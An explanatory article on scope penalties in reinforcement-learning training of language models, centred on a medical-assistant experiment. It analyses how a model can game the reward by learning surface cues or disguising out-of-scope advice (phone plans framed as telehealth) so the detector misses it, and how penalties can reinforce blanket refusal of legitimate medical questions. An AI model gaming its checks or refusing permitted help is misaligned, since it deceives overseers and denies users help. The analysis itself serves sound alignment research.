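# Scope penalties in language-model training: do they teach a model its limits or how to get round the rule?

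## What is a scope penalty, and how does it enter training?

A scope penalty is a cut in the reward a language model receives during training when an automatic check classes its answer as out of scope. Scope is the set of subjects and tasks that a developer wants an assistant to handle, such as medicine, cooking or one company's products. Developers apply the penalty during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. The developer hopes that after enough penalised answers the model will keep to its subject without being told to. It may instead learn to write out-of-scope answers that pass the check. The most direct evidence on which of these happens comes from one small study from September 2025, though there are stronger experiments on other kinds of penalty.

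In that study, Madan's *ArGen* (2025), a user tells a medical assistant about a persistent cough and asks about a phone plan in the same message. The model Madan started from drifted into financial advice. The developer wanted guidance on the cough and a brief, polite refusal on the phone plan. Drift means giving substantive content outside the scope, whether or not any check detects it, so comparing phone plans would count. Refusing the whole message would be over-refusal, because the assistant is meant to help with problems like the cough.

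Operators, the businesses that build products on a model, have commercial reasons to limit what it discusses. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lets operators stop the model from producing content unrelated to their core use. It gives the example of an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather, because customers might take a remark about a storm as an authoritative forecast of delays. A clinic whose assistant recommends a phone contract has a similar problem, since nobody at the clinic has checked the advice. Anthropic also wants the model to tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere.

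Whether a request is in scope often depends on the intent behind the instructions. In an example from OpenAI's comparable document, the *Model Spec* (2025), a user asks a recipe app's assistant for the latest sports news. The developer's instructions never mention sport, but the assistant should steer the user back to cooking because the request goes against the spirit of those instructions. In Anthropic's document, by contrast, an assistant for one software product can typically help with a general coding question, since the operator would probably want that too. A scope penalty needs software that can tell such cases apart, as a person usually can.

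### One step of training

In reinforcement learning, the model gets a score rather than a correct answer to copy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that the model writes its answer token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and typically receives a single score after the last token. If the model answers the mixed message with sound advice on the cough and a page on phone tariffs, it gets one score for the whole answer and no indication of which sentences lowered the score. It can learn that only from comparisons across many answers, so it will tend to pick up whatever feature best separates the penalised answers from the rest.

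With a scope penalty, one step of training runs as follows.

1. The training software takes a prompt and samples several answers to it from the current model (six, in Madan's study).
2. A neural network scores each answer for quality. This score is the learned reward.
3. A rule-based check examines each answer and returns a verdict or a penalty.
4. The software combines score and penalty into one number per answer.
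5. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the better-scoring answers become more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely.

The second and third steps can run side by side, and the whole cycle repeats over thousands of prompts.

The learned reward mainly comes from either a reward model or a judge model. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people, or another AI system, have marked the better one, and the model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. A judge model is a general language model that grades answers against written criteria in its prompt. Madan used Google's Gemini as a judge, with a description of each criterion and a few graded examples. Both kinds of model measure quality imperfectly. Yang and colleagues list known weaknesses of judges, including a bias towards long answers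 and poor reliability on complicated facts. Scope is difficult to score for a more basic reason, which is that the user did ask about the phone plan, so a model that scores helpfulness may well give a high mark to an answer that deals with it.

Madan used Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) to turn scores into model updates. Older methods train a second network to estimate the expected reward. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward-based training, GRPO instead uses the average reward of the sampled answers as its baseline. An answer's reward minus that average is its group-relative advantage. The update makes answers of that kind more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The example below uses invented numbers for four answers to the cough message, with a penalty that removes all reward from any answer that drifts.

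| Answer | Learned reward | Advantage without penalty | Reward after penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough advice and a full comparison of phone plans | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Cough advice and one recommended plan | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Cough advice and a short refusal on the phone plan | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Refusal of the whole message | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

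Without the penalty, training pushes the model towards phone advice. Adding the penalty makes training push hardest towards the answer the developer wanted. It also moves the blanket refusal from strongly discouraged to neutral, although the reward for refusing has not changed.

One more term enters the calculation. Left to chase reward alone, a model can wander into strange text that happens to score well and lose abilities that it had before. Developers therefore have the algorithm maximise

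expected reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

where the reference is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for answers have moved from those of the reference, and β sets the price of moving. The term works as a leash. It makes bizarre solutions expensive, and it also resists the intended lesson a little, since the starting model is the one that gave the phone advice. In Madan's set-up the reference itself changes periodically during training, so the leash limits the speed of change more than the total distance.

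### Where the rule check comes from

The check in step 3 is modeled on the policy engines used in cloud computing. Open Policy Agent's *What is Policy?* describes a policy engine as taking rules and data as input and producing decisions as output. The standard example is a gateway that receives requests from outside programs and queries the engine about whether to allow them. The engine applies the written rules and returns a decision, and the gateway forwards or rejects the request. Because the engine decides and the gateway enforces, the people responsible for the rules can read and change them without touching the gateway's code.

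Open Policy Agent is a widely used open-source engine of this type, and its users write rules in a dedicated language called Rego. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts shared software for cloud systems, accepted it as an early-stage project in April 2018 and gave it full "graduated" status in February 2021. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021) names Goldman Sachs, Netflix, Pinterest and T-Mobile among the companies running it in production. The idea is easy to carry over to training because the engine's decision need not be a yes or a no. Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy*, a page of the project's documentation, allows any structured data as the result, so a rule could return a severity level or a number for the training software to use as a penalty.

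In reinforcement learning, "policy" usually means the model under training, so Madan has to distinguish the "RL policy" from the "governance policy". From here on, "policy" always means a rule. Madan wrote the rules as Python functions in the style of Open Policy Agent instead of running Open Policy Agent itself, which avoids calls to an external server during training.

The input does not carry over so easily. Cloud rules mostly concern facts stored in separate fields, such as a user's name, a server's region or the account someone wants to withdraw money from. An assistant's answer is free text, and no field in it records whether it contains financial advice. A detector has to judge that before any rule can act on it. The detector may be a list of keywords, a program, a trained classifier or another judge model. Writing the rule as code helps auditors inspect it, but does not make the detector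 more accurate.

### A penalty in training and a filter at run time

The same check can also work as a filter once the product is in use, blocking, redacting or rewriting answers that break a rule before they reach the user. The filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the model will keep producing the same phone advice and the filter will have to catch it each time. A penalty changes the weights during training, so the trained model may stay in scope with no check running.

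When rules change, a filter can be updated faster than a model can be retrained. Madan imagines a medical assistant, trained under British health-service guidance, that must comply with a new restriction on antibiotic advice. The developer adds a rule to the filter and the product complies within minutes, whereas retraining could take days. Madan presents this as a way to keep a model aligned without retraining it, but the update changes only the filter, and the weights still reflect the old rules until someone retrains the model. The run-time filter was also largely a design at that point, since the published code used the checks to shape rewards and did not filter answers through a separate policy server.

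The two uses differ most when the detector makes a mistake. Suppose it fails to recognise phone advice that contains no prices. As a filter, it lets such answers through about as often as the model would have written them anyway. As a penalty, it leaves them with their full reward while similar answers that it does recognise lose theirs, so each update makes the missed answers more common.

### Reward hacking and three possible outcomes

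That growth is an instance of reward hacking, which means gaining high reward through a flaw in how the reward is computed, without doing what the developer intended. Yang and colleagues retell the classic example of a boat in a racing game that earned points for collecting items as well as for winning. The boat circled one small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. The general principle is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how this happens in language models. Early in training, the proxy (the reward the software can compute) mostly matches the quality the developer wants. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual answers that the scoring system handles badly, and for those answers the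 proxy no longer matches that quality.

All of this can happen without a scheming model. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), summing up the earlier literature, treats the gap as a property of the proxy rather than of the optimiser's intent. Adding a rule does not necessarily close the gap. Yang and colleagues warn that every extra component of a reward gives the model something new to exploit, and a scope penalty is an extra component.

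So a model that has trained under a scope penalty, and now seldom triggers it, could have learned any of three things.

The model may have learned the boundary. If so, it declines the phone question however the user words it, and it declines a question about mortgages even if mortgages never came up in training. It still answers a medical question that mentions a phone, such as whether late-night scrolling can cause headaches.

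The model may have learned only the surface features that the check rewards. If the detector is a word list, the model might stop writing "tariff" and "contract" and start opening its answers with a line about being a medical assistant. Whether the substance stays in scope is then partly luck. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning, the proxy reward depended on surface features of the answer. Over about 15,000 scorings, it climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed flat. In the second half of training, the true reward averaged 0.03 and the proxy averaged 1.02. That proxy measured little besides surface features, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how often it would happen with a scope check.

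Or the model may have learned forms of drift that the check misses. For example, it might still recommend a phone plan, but as a tip for reducing stress during an illness, so that the check classifies the passage as health advice. The numbers in the table show how training could favour this. If the check misses the answer with one recommended plan, that answer keeps its 0.8, the average of the four rises to 0.4, and its advantage becomes +0.4, while the answer the developer wanted gets +0.2. Training now reinforces the disguised drift more than the honest refusal, because the penalty has removed open drift.

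A single model can do all of these on different prompts, and they look alike during training because each makes penalties rarer and raises the reward. Madan reports a large fall in scope violations but leaves open whether the model learned the idea of a duty to stay in its domain or picked up "brittle, keyword-based heuristics".

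## What does the model learn when a penalty is combined with a learned reward?

Training compares each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt (the group), so penalising one answer changes the advantage of all the rest, including answers the detector never flagged. A penalty can therefore affect what the model learns about refusals or disguised drift, even if neither is ever penalised.

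In the formulas below, Q is an answer's learned reward, and V is 1 if the detector flags the answer as out of scope and 0 otherwise.

### Four ways to combine the two scores

The simplest method is subtraction:

R = Q − c × V

The developer fixes c, the size of the penalty. All flagged answers drop by the same amount, so they keep their order among themselves, and a flagged answer still beats an unflagged one if its quality score is higher by more than c. With c at 0.1, a flagged phone-plan comparison that scores 0.8 would still outrank a polite refusal that scores 0.6. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, use subtraction against reward hacking in general. They estimate how much of an answer's reward comes from features typical of known hacked answers, and subtract a multiple of that amount. Like c, the multiple has to be chosen by hand.

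Multiplication scales the reward down instead:

R = m × Q, with m between 0 and 1

Here m is 1 for an unflagged answer and smaller for a flagged one. Multiplying by m lowers the highest-scoring flagged answers the most. A factor of 0.3 lowers a score of 0.8 by 0.56, but a score of 0.2 by only 0.14. Equally penalised answers stay in the same order with smaller gaps between them, until at m = 0 they all tie. Multiplication also works as a penalty only if the learned reward can't go below zero, because a factor of 0.3 would raise a score of −1 to −0.3.

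Madan uses both at once:

R = P_scope × Σ λ_i R_i + P_sev

The R_i are the judge model's scores for safety, scope and helpfulness, and the λ_i are their weights. P_scope is the multiplying factor. P_sev is a severity penalty, −1 for a major violation and −0.5 for a minor one. Madan first states the formula with P_scope as either 0 or 1, but the published code uses a scale that depends on both the question and the answer. If the question is core medicine, an answer about something integral to care, such as health insurance, keeps its full reward, one only loosely connected to healthcare keeps 30 per cent, and one clearly outside medicine keeps none.

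When the factor is zero, the quality scores drop out of the formula and only the severity penalty remains. Every major violation then earns exactly −1, whether it contains one sentence of phone advice or a page. The weighted scores can't fall below zero, so every unflagged answer, however useless, scores higher than any major violation. Scope also affects the reward three times, through one of the judge's scores, the factor and the severity penalty.

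The remaining method sets a limit on how often the model may break the rule and lets the software find the size of the penalty. The aim is to maximise the average Q while the violation rate stays at or below some level d. In practice the software subtracts a penalty whose multiplier μ it keeps adjusting:

R = Q − μ × V

μ ← max(0, μ + α × (violation rate − d))

The constant α sets how fast the multiplier changes. If the developer tolerates 2 per cent and the detector flags 34 per cent of answers, then with α at 0.5 the multiplier rises by 0.16 at the next update. Once the rate falls below 2 per cent, the multiplier shrinks. Beigi and colleagues compare this to a thermostat. At any moment, answers rank as they would under subtraction, but the ranking shifts as the multiplier changes during training. A good phone-plan comparison may outrank a refusal in the first few updates and fall behind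 it later.

This is attractive because a tolerable violation rate is easier to state than the right number of reward points. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) works out the method for GRPO and tests it in a small grid world, a driving simulation and a mathematics task. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) sets out a version for language models, with limits on things like toxicity, though its main experiment was a small text-based navigation game. None of these tests concerned an assistant's subject boundary. The formula uses the violation rate measured by the detector, so if disguised drift replaces open drift, the measured rate falls and the multiplier falls with it. The guarantee that Beigi and colleagues describe, that hacking stays under the ceiling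 once training has converged, therefore applies only to the measured rate.

### One message and four answers

This example applies Madan's combined formula to the earlier message about a cough and a phone plan. It uses the weights given for the experiment, which are 0.4 for safety, 0.3 for scope and 0.3 for helpfulness, although another passage of the same paper gives scope the 0.4. The scores are invented for illustration.

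Answer A deals with the cough and declines to recommend a phone plan. Answer B deals with both, and the detector flags it as a major violation. Answer C refuses the whole message. Answer D also recommends a phone plan but presents it as advice on telehealth (medical appointments by phone or video), and the detector does not flag it.

| Answer | Safety / scope / helpfulness | Weighted sum | Advantage without penalty | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
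|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cough advice, declines phone plan | 0.9 / 1.0 / 0.6 | 0.84 | +0.08 | 0.84 | +0.50 |
| B: answers both, flagged | 0.9 / 0.2 / 0.9 | 0.69 | −0.07 | −1.00 | −1.34 |
| C: refuses everything | 0.8 / 1.0 / 0.2 | 0.68 | −0.08 | 0.68 | +0.34 |
| D: phone plan as telehealth, not flagged | 0.9 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.84 | +0.08 | 0.84 | +0.50 |

Without the penalty, training slightly favours A and D and slightly discourages B and C. The penalty on B lowers the group's average from 0.76 to 0.34. Answer C is unchanged, but it moves from below the average to well above it. The same update therefore discourages B, as the developer wanted, but also reinforces blanket refusal and disguised drift.

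Suppose the model starts out giving each answer a quarter of the time, and one large update multiplies each answer's probability by e raised to its advantage, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With the penalty, B falls from 25 per cent to about 5, A and D rise to about 33 per cent each, and the blanket refusal rises to 28. Without the penalty, the refusal would have fallen to 23.

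The further B's reward drops, the more the refusal, C, gains. In this group, C has a positive advantage once B's reward is below 0.36, and halving B's reward is just enough to achieve this. Multiplying it by zero gives C an advantage of +0.09, and Madan's combination of a zero factor and a severity penalty gives it +0.34. So for a while, a harsher penalty on open drift also reinforces refusal more strongly.

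Training encourages blanket refusal only while B is common. Once B is rare, a typical group might hold only A, C and D. Their average is 0.79, so C's advantage is −0.11, and training starts to discourage blanket refusal again. The model can still get stuck if by then it refuses so often that it seldom samples anything else, even though the reward favours the right behaviour.

Disguised drift gets no such correction. D ties with A before the penalty, during it and after B has gone. The exact tie comes from the invented scores. If scope had a weight of 0.4 and safety 0.3, A would lead by 0.85 to 0.83, and a judge slightly more impressed by D's helpfulness would put D ahead. But whatever the scores, a larger penalty can't separate A from D, because the penalty never applies to D. Only the learned reward can, through whatever small difference the judge happens to notice.

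Where B's lost probability goes also depends on what the model could already write. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of training as moving probability among answers the model already gives. In one experiment they rewarded models only for producing an exact line from a film. A model that initially produced the line about 3.5 per cent of the time learned to do it reliably, after roughly 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5 per cent never learned. Exact quotation is a much odder task than declining half a question, but the same logic should apply. A small model may write full answers and full refusals fluently but almost never write the mixed answer A. If A doesn't appear in the groups, no update can reinforce it, and B's lost probability goes to C and D.

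### When the whole group breaks the rule

If the model drifts in all four answers and the detector catches every one, Madan's formula gives each answer a reward of −1. The average is also −1, so every advantage is zero and the rewards from that prompt don't change the model. Only the KL term still affects the update, and early in training it pulls the model back towards a reference model that drifts.

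This happens most often on the prompts where the model most needs to learn. If the model drifts on a given prompt 90 per cent of the time and the software samples six answers, as Madan's did, then about 53 per cent of groups contain only drifting answers. At a drift rate of 50 per cent, under 2 per cent do. These figures assume that the six samples are independent and the detector is perfect. A penalty that removes all differences in reward among drifting answers is therefore slow to start working on prompts where the model usually drifts, though it finishes quickly on easier ones.

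Subtracting a penalty preserves the training signal. But if the software subtracts the same amount from every answer in the group, the penalty cancels out when the answers are compared, and the advantages are the same as with no penalty. Training then reinforces the drifting answer with the highest learned reward, which may well be the most thorough phone-plan comparison. Multiplying every learned reward by 0.3 has the same effect at 30 per cent of the strength.

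Madan states a theorem that appears to rule this out, but its conclusion does not follow from its premise. The premise, that the total reward is never positive under a hard violation, is correct because a factor of zero removes everything except a severity penalty, which is zero or negative. Madan concludes that the gradient, the direction in which an update moves the weights, is guaranteed to push the model away from violations. But the advantage determines the strength and direction of that push, and it can be positive even when the reward is negative if the rest of the group did worse.

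If three answers in a group each earn −1 for major violations, and a fourth earns −0.5 for a minor violation whose quality score the factor has also set to zero, the average reward is −0.875. The minor violation then has an advantage of +0.375, so the update makes it more likely. Madan's proof correctly shows that a penalised answer always earns less than the same answer unpenalised, but training compares each answer with the other answers in its group. Madan's formula for the gradient, directly after the proof, allows for this by subtracting a baseline from the reward.

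The theorem would still fail without the baseline, because a baseline that depends only on the prompt changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction. For an idealised model that could adjust the probability of each answer separately, the average update raises the probability of any answer whose reward is above the model's current average, even if that reward is negative.

A weaker claim is true and still useful. If all the flagged answers in a group earn the same −1, and at least one answer earns more, then every flagged answer has a negative advantage. These conditions hold in the example of the four answers, and probably in most groups once the model has begun to comply some of the time. But the claim applies only to violations that the detector flags, and it doesn't determine where the probability goes. It would hold equally well if the model moved all of B's share to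 blanket refusal or all of it to telehealth advice.

### All-or-nothing and graded penalties

The minor violation's gain in that last group isn't obviously bad. If a model drifts out of scope in every sample, going from a page of phone advice to one sentence is progress, and training can only reward that progress if the two answers get different scores. An all-or-nothing penalty gives them the same score. If the penalty is subtracted from the learned reward, it can even encourage the model to drift further, because an answer already penalized for one sentence of phone advice can earn a higher helpfulness score by adding a page.

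The best evidence on graded scores comes from a neighbouring problem. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeIF*, trained models to follow instructions about form, such as a word limit for each paragraph. ("Scope" in their paper means the part of a text that an instruction covers, which has nothing to do with an assistant's subject.) They measure how far the text misses the permitted range, divide by a typical size for that range to get a relative violation v, and compute

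r = exp(−3v)

Full compliance scores 1. If the limit and the typical size are both 100 words, a paragraph of 120 words scores 0.55 and one of 200 words scores 0.05. When an instruction covers several paragraphs, the score is the geometric mean of their scores, so one very bad paragraph lowers it sharply.

Partial credit creates an obvious loophole, which is to half-satisfy many instructions instead of satisfying any. Wen and colleagues close it in the way they add up the scores. For an answer to a prompt with n instructions, the reward is

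R = (number fully satisfied + average r of the violated ones) / n

The partial credit is always worth less than one satisfied instruction, so it can only separate answers that satisfy the same number.

Wen and colleagues compared three rewards on two models, using the average score on four instruction-following benchmarks. An all-or-nothing reward for satisfying every instruction raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 40.6 to 47.3. Counting the satisfied instructions raised it to 50.0, and the graded reward raised it to 52.8. With the same three rewards, an 8-billion-parameter model went from 42.2 to 49.4, 53.3 and 55.2. Simply averaging the graded scores, without the rule that full compliance comes first, lowered the results to 51.6 and 53.5. The gains probably came from having fewer ties, since answers with identical rewards give the model no signal about which is better. The share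 of pairs of answers to the same prompt with identical rewards fell sharply as the reward became finer.

Clay and colleagues found something similar in their film-quote task. Rewarding a model for getting closer to the quote, letter by letter, can teach it to produce the quote even if it almost never did before. They stress that this finer-grained reward must be correct as well as dense.

That condition is harder to meet for scope than for word counts. Software can count words, but there is no agreed measure of how far a passage on telehealth tariffs has strayed from medicine, so a judge model has to grade it, and the judge's uncertainty carries over into the reward. The grades also change in steps. Under the scale in Madan's code, phone advice in answer to a medical question keeps none of its reward if the detector classes it as clearly outside medicine, 30 per cent if it seems loosely connected,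 and all of it if it is classed as integral to care. The step from 0.3 to 1 is much larger than the step from 0 to 0.3, and a model can make it by reframing the advice without changing the advice itself.

A penalty can also depend on an error's cause instead of its size. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues at the bank Capital One (2026) trained a model that checks users' messages against a company's written rules and may reason before giving a verdict. The model lost 1.25 points if its reasoning overturned a verdict that would have been right, and 0.75 if the verdict would have been wrong with or without reasoning. A scope penalty could similarly distinguish, for example, drift that the user asked for from drift that the model introduced unprompted, though Madan's penalty does so only roughly, through the class of the question.

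### When one penalty drowns the other scores

The discussion so far has used plain advantages, but GRPO in its original form also divides them by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. This keeps updates similar in size whether the rewards for a prompt differ a lot or a little, but it works poorly when there is a single heavy penalty.

In the example, A's weighted sum is 0.16 higher than C's, and the model learns from this difference to help with the cough instead of refusing everything. Without the penalty, the standard deviation of the four rewards is 0.078, and the scaled gap between A and C is about 2.1. When the penalty sets B's reward to −1, the standard deviation rises to 0.78 and the scaled gap shrinks tenfold to about 0.2, although neither answer has changed and the developer has not touched the weights on safety or helpfulness. The model now gets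 a strong training signal about B and a weak one about everything else.

Girgis and colleagues prove a general version of this. When software adds up the rewards and penalties and then divides by the spread of the total, they all share one denominator. Raising the multiplier on one constraint changes that denominator, and therefore the effective weight of the quality reward and every other constraint. This is a serious problem for a method that keeps adjusting its multiplier, because each adjustment has side effects that the next one has to compensate for.

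Madan's training run used the settings in the appendix, which switch the division off, so the gap between A and C stays at 0.16 with or without the penalty. But the settings also cap the size of each update. If a large penalty pushes an update over the cap, the software scales the whole update down, which also shrinks the effect of small differences.

The usual remedy is to normalise each reward separately and then add them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the standard argument for this in *GDPO*. Suppose two answers can each earn one point for correctness and one for format. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one point, adding the rewards first and then dividing by the spread gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are the same if the other answer earns both points, so the second success adds nothing to the signal. With separate normalisation, the advantages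 in the second case grow to −1.41 and +1.41. *BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves more generally that adding first maps different trade-offs between rewards to the same advantage. Others have adopted the remedy for practical reasons. Kazemi Rad and colleagues did so because the component that varied most within a group could otherwise dominate the update, and they did not want formatting to outweigh correct verdicts. *Decomposer* (2026), on turning sheet music into computer programs, gives the same reason.

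When the quality score and the violation flag are normalised separately and given equal weight, the advantages of the four answers are +1.58 for A, −2.67 for B, −0.49 for C and +1.58 for D. The gap between A and C returns to 2.1, and training discourages blanket refusal (C) from the first update. C's advantage would be positive only if the penalty had more than about 1.8 times the weight of the quality score.

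Separate normalisation helps a good deal with the refusal, but not reliably with D, the disguised drift, which still has the same flag as A. If the software also normalises safety, scope and helpfulness separately, A and D no longer tie, but with these numbers D scores higher, by 0.47 to 0.43 before the penalty term. The helpfulness scores are less spread out than the scope scores, so each point of helpfulness counts for more after the division.

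The experimental results are encouraging, though most don't concern scope. Liu and colleagues trained small models to call software tools, solve mathematics problems and write code, always rewarding form or length as well as correctness. Separate normalisation did better throughout, by up to 6.3 per cent in accuracy on competition mathematics. With ordinary GRPO, correctness in the mathematics task began to fall after about 400 steps. Liu and colleagues also tried dropping the division, as Madan did; on tool calling, models trained this way matched the gains in correctness but never properly learned the format. Girgis and colleagues report steadier learning in their grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping in lava or draining its battery, and better adherence to the constraints in the driving and mathematics tasks.

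The remedy has limits. If the detector flags every answer in a group, the flag does not vary, so the penalty still contributes nothing. Three answers that each satisfy exactly one of two checks can also still tie. Liu and colleagues suggest that separate normalisation would tell them apart, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and still cancel, so the answers get different scores only if the weights differ. Girgis and colleagues also note that their method no longer optimises exactly the objective that the developer wrote down.

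Liu and colleagues also found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model tends to optimise for the easy one almost regardless of the weights. No form of normalisation removes this problem. The scope reward is easy to earn, because a model that refuses everything gets it in full. Liu and colleagues address this with a gate, which counts the easy reward only if the hard one has reached a threshold. Madan's factor is also a gate, but it works in reverse, counting helpfulness only if the answer is in scope.

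If a developer reversed the gate and gave credit for scope only to answers with a helpfulness score of at least 0.5, the blanket refusal's weighted sum would drop from 0.68 to 0.38, and the other three would stay the same. If the penalty on B set its reward to zero, the refusal's plain advantage would fall from +0.09 to −0.14. If the penalty set B's reward to −1, the refusal's advantage would fall from +0.34 to +0.12 and remain positive, so the gate would discourage the refusal in this group only if the penalty on B were mild.

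## What did the medical-assistant experiment show?

Madan trained one small language model with the combined reward, and it then kept to medicine far more reliably. Scores from a second judge, not used in training, also showed this improvement. But a model trained on the first judge's scores alone, without the penalties, stayed in scope about as well. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a judge's scores can teach a small model to stay in scope, but poor evidence that the scope penalty caused the improvement.

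### The model, the prompts and the judges

The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Madan chose a small model partly so that groups without much computing power could do the same, and ran the main experiments on a single graphics processor. The assistant, MedGuide-AI, was supposed to offer general health information without diagnosing or prescribing. Its three goals were safety, staying in scope and helpfulness. The first two are named *ahimsa* (non-harm) and *dharma* (duty), after ideas in Indian philosophy, and helpfulness is the average of four grades for clarity, completeness, relevance and empathy.

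Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated about 6,000 training prompts in the voice of ordinary patients. Some were medical questions, from emergencies to routine prevention. Others were about other fields, and some began with a health worry and moved on to money, law or technology, like the message about the cough and the phone plan. Software removed near-duplicates and checked the prompts for medical terms, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini sorted them by urgency. In training, Gemini graded the six answers to each prompt, and an OpenAI model graded them if a call to Gemini failed.

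Madan used 100 further scenarios to compare the model before and after training. Gemini again graded the answers, as did the held-out judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The instructions published with the code use the same script to generate training and test prompts, so the test probably measures how the model handles familiar kinds of request more than how it handles unfamiliar ones.

### How the check assigns a class

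The check puts every answer into one of four classes, S0 to S3. Each question also has a class, which the software stores with the prompt before training begins. The two classes together determine how much of the reward the answer keeps.

| Class of answer | What it covers | Reward kept if the question is S0 | Reward kept if the question is S1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | Core medicine: diagnoses, treatments, disease processes, drugs | All | All |
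| S1 | Matters integral to care: health insurance, medical coding, hospital workflow | All | All |
| S2 | Topics loosely connected to healthcare | 30% | 50% |
| S3 | Clearly outside medicine: finance, law, software, politics | None | None |

An S2 answer to an S2 question incurs no penalty. A similar scheme for safety compares how urgent the question is with how strongly the answer recommends seeking care. Advising too little care lowers the safety score more than advising too much.

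Madan describes the scope detector in two incompatible ways. In several passages, it is a Python function that compares the answer with lists of keywords. The printed code instead sends the question and the answer to Gemini, which returns a score from 0 to 1 for keeping to the domain, a class from S0 to S3, and a yes or no on whether the answer gives advice from outside the domain. Python then looks up the factor in a table and multiplies the domain score by it. The code records a violation if Gemini returned yes, if the multiplied score is below 0.5 or if the factor is zero. When Gemini's reply contains no class, the code defaults to S3, so a garbled reply counts against the model. The printed code is probably closer to what ran, because the results refer to classes that would be hard to assign with a keyword list.

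The rules therefore do little. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a paper on keeping records of what AI agents do, points out that a policy engine compares existing fields but does not create them. In this experiment, Gemini creates the field, and the table only converts Gemini's verdict into a number.

Madan presents the method as combining a learned judge that gives soft guidance with explicit rules that set hard limits. In the printed code, however, the scope score and the class that triggers the penalty both come from a single Gemini reply. If Gemini misreads a phone-plan sales pitch as telehealth advice, the score and the penalty will usually both be wrong.

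### The main results

The table compares the untrained model with the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training).

| Measure | Judge | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope score | Claude | 0.564 | 0.964 | +70.9% |
| | Gemini | 0.506 | 0.906 | +79.1% |
| Safety score | Claude | 0.772 | 0.812 | +5.2% |
| | Gemini | 0.755 | 0.902 | +19.5% |
| Helpfulness score | Claude | 0.595 | 0.551 | −7.4% |
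| | Gemini | 0.694 | 0.748 | +7.8% |
| Combined score | Claude | 0.636 | 0.795 | +25.0% |
| | Gemini | 0.637 | 0.857 | +34.5% |
| Answers with scope violations | Claude | 34% | 4% | −88.2% |
| | Gemini | 33% | 4% | −87.9% |

Madan's abstract reports a 70.9 per cent improvement in scope adherence, which is the relative rise in Claude's average scope score. The violation count is easier to interpret. Out of 100 answers, 34 broke the scope rule before training and 4 did afterwards. With a sample of that size, the true rate after training could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 per cent on similar prompts, still far below 34.

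The two measures overlap because the code multiplies the scope score by the penalty factor. An S3 answer to a medical question scores zero for scope, no matter how Gemini or Claude otherwise graded it. Much of the rise in the scope score therefore reflects the same fall in violations.

The violation rate also depends on how many of the 100 scenarios tempt the model to drift, a number Madan does not give. If only 40 did, the model's drift rate on tempting prompts fell from 85 per cent to 10 per cent, and a clinic whose patients often ask about money would see more drift than the overall rate of 4 per cent suggests.

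Almost all of the gain in the combined score comes from scope. By Claude's grades, the combined score rose by 0.159. Scope contributed 0.160, and the small gain in safety and small loss in helpfulness nearly cancelled out. This calculation uses the weights in the settings published with the code, which are 0.4 for scope and 0.3 each for safety and helpfulness. Of the paper's two sets of weights, only this one reproduces the published combined scores for both judges, before and after training.

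The same arithmetic shows that the combined score in the table is a weighted sum without the severity penalty. One S3 answer that gave a user steps for fixing a crashing computer scored 0.43, but its reward under the training formula would have been negative.

### Where the two judges disagree

Scope scores rose by 0.400 under both judges, and the percentage gains differ only because Gemini's grades started lower. If the model had merely learned Gemini's quirks, the gain should have been smaller when Claude did the grading, as it was for safety, where scores rose by 0.147 under Gemini but only 0.040 under Claude. Helpfulness scores rose by 0.054 under Gemini and fell by 0.044 under Claude.

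One explanation is that training taught the model to write in a way that Gemini scores highly, the usual risk of training against a judge. Another is that the two judges score caution differently. Madan cites research in which judge models marked answers down for phrases such as "I am not a doctor", whether or not the content was correct, and a medical assistant trained to be careful will use many such phrases. Ratings from patients or doctors would help to distinguish between these explanations, but all the published scores come from judge models, and Madan lists user studies as future work.

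Claude's agreement with Gemini on scope is also limited evidence, because both judges used the same definitions of what counts as medical. Comparing them tests whether the model exploited something peculiar to Gemini, but it can't reveal a weakness in the definitions. If insurance counts as integral to care under the shared instructions, Claude will accept an answer about insurance just as Gemini did.

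The loss in helpfulness is ambiguous too. The developer should expect some loss, since declining the phone question gives a less complete answer than comparing tariffs. But the loss could equally come from the model refusing or shortening answers to proper medical questions. The published averages combine both kinds of prompt, so they don't show where the loss came from.

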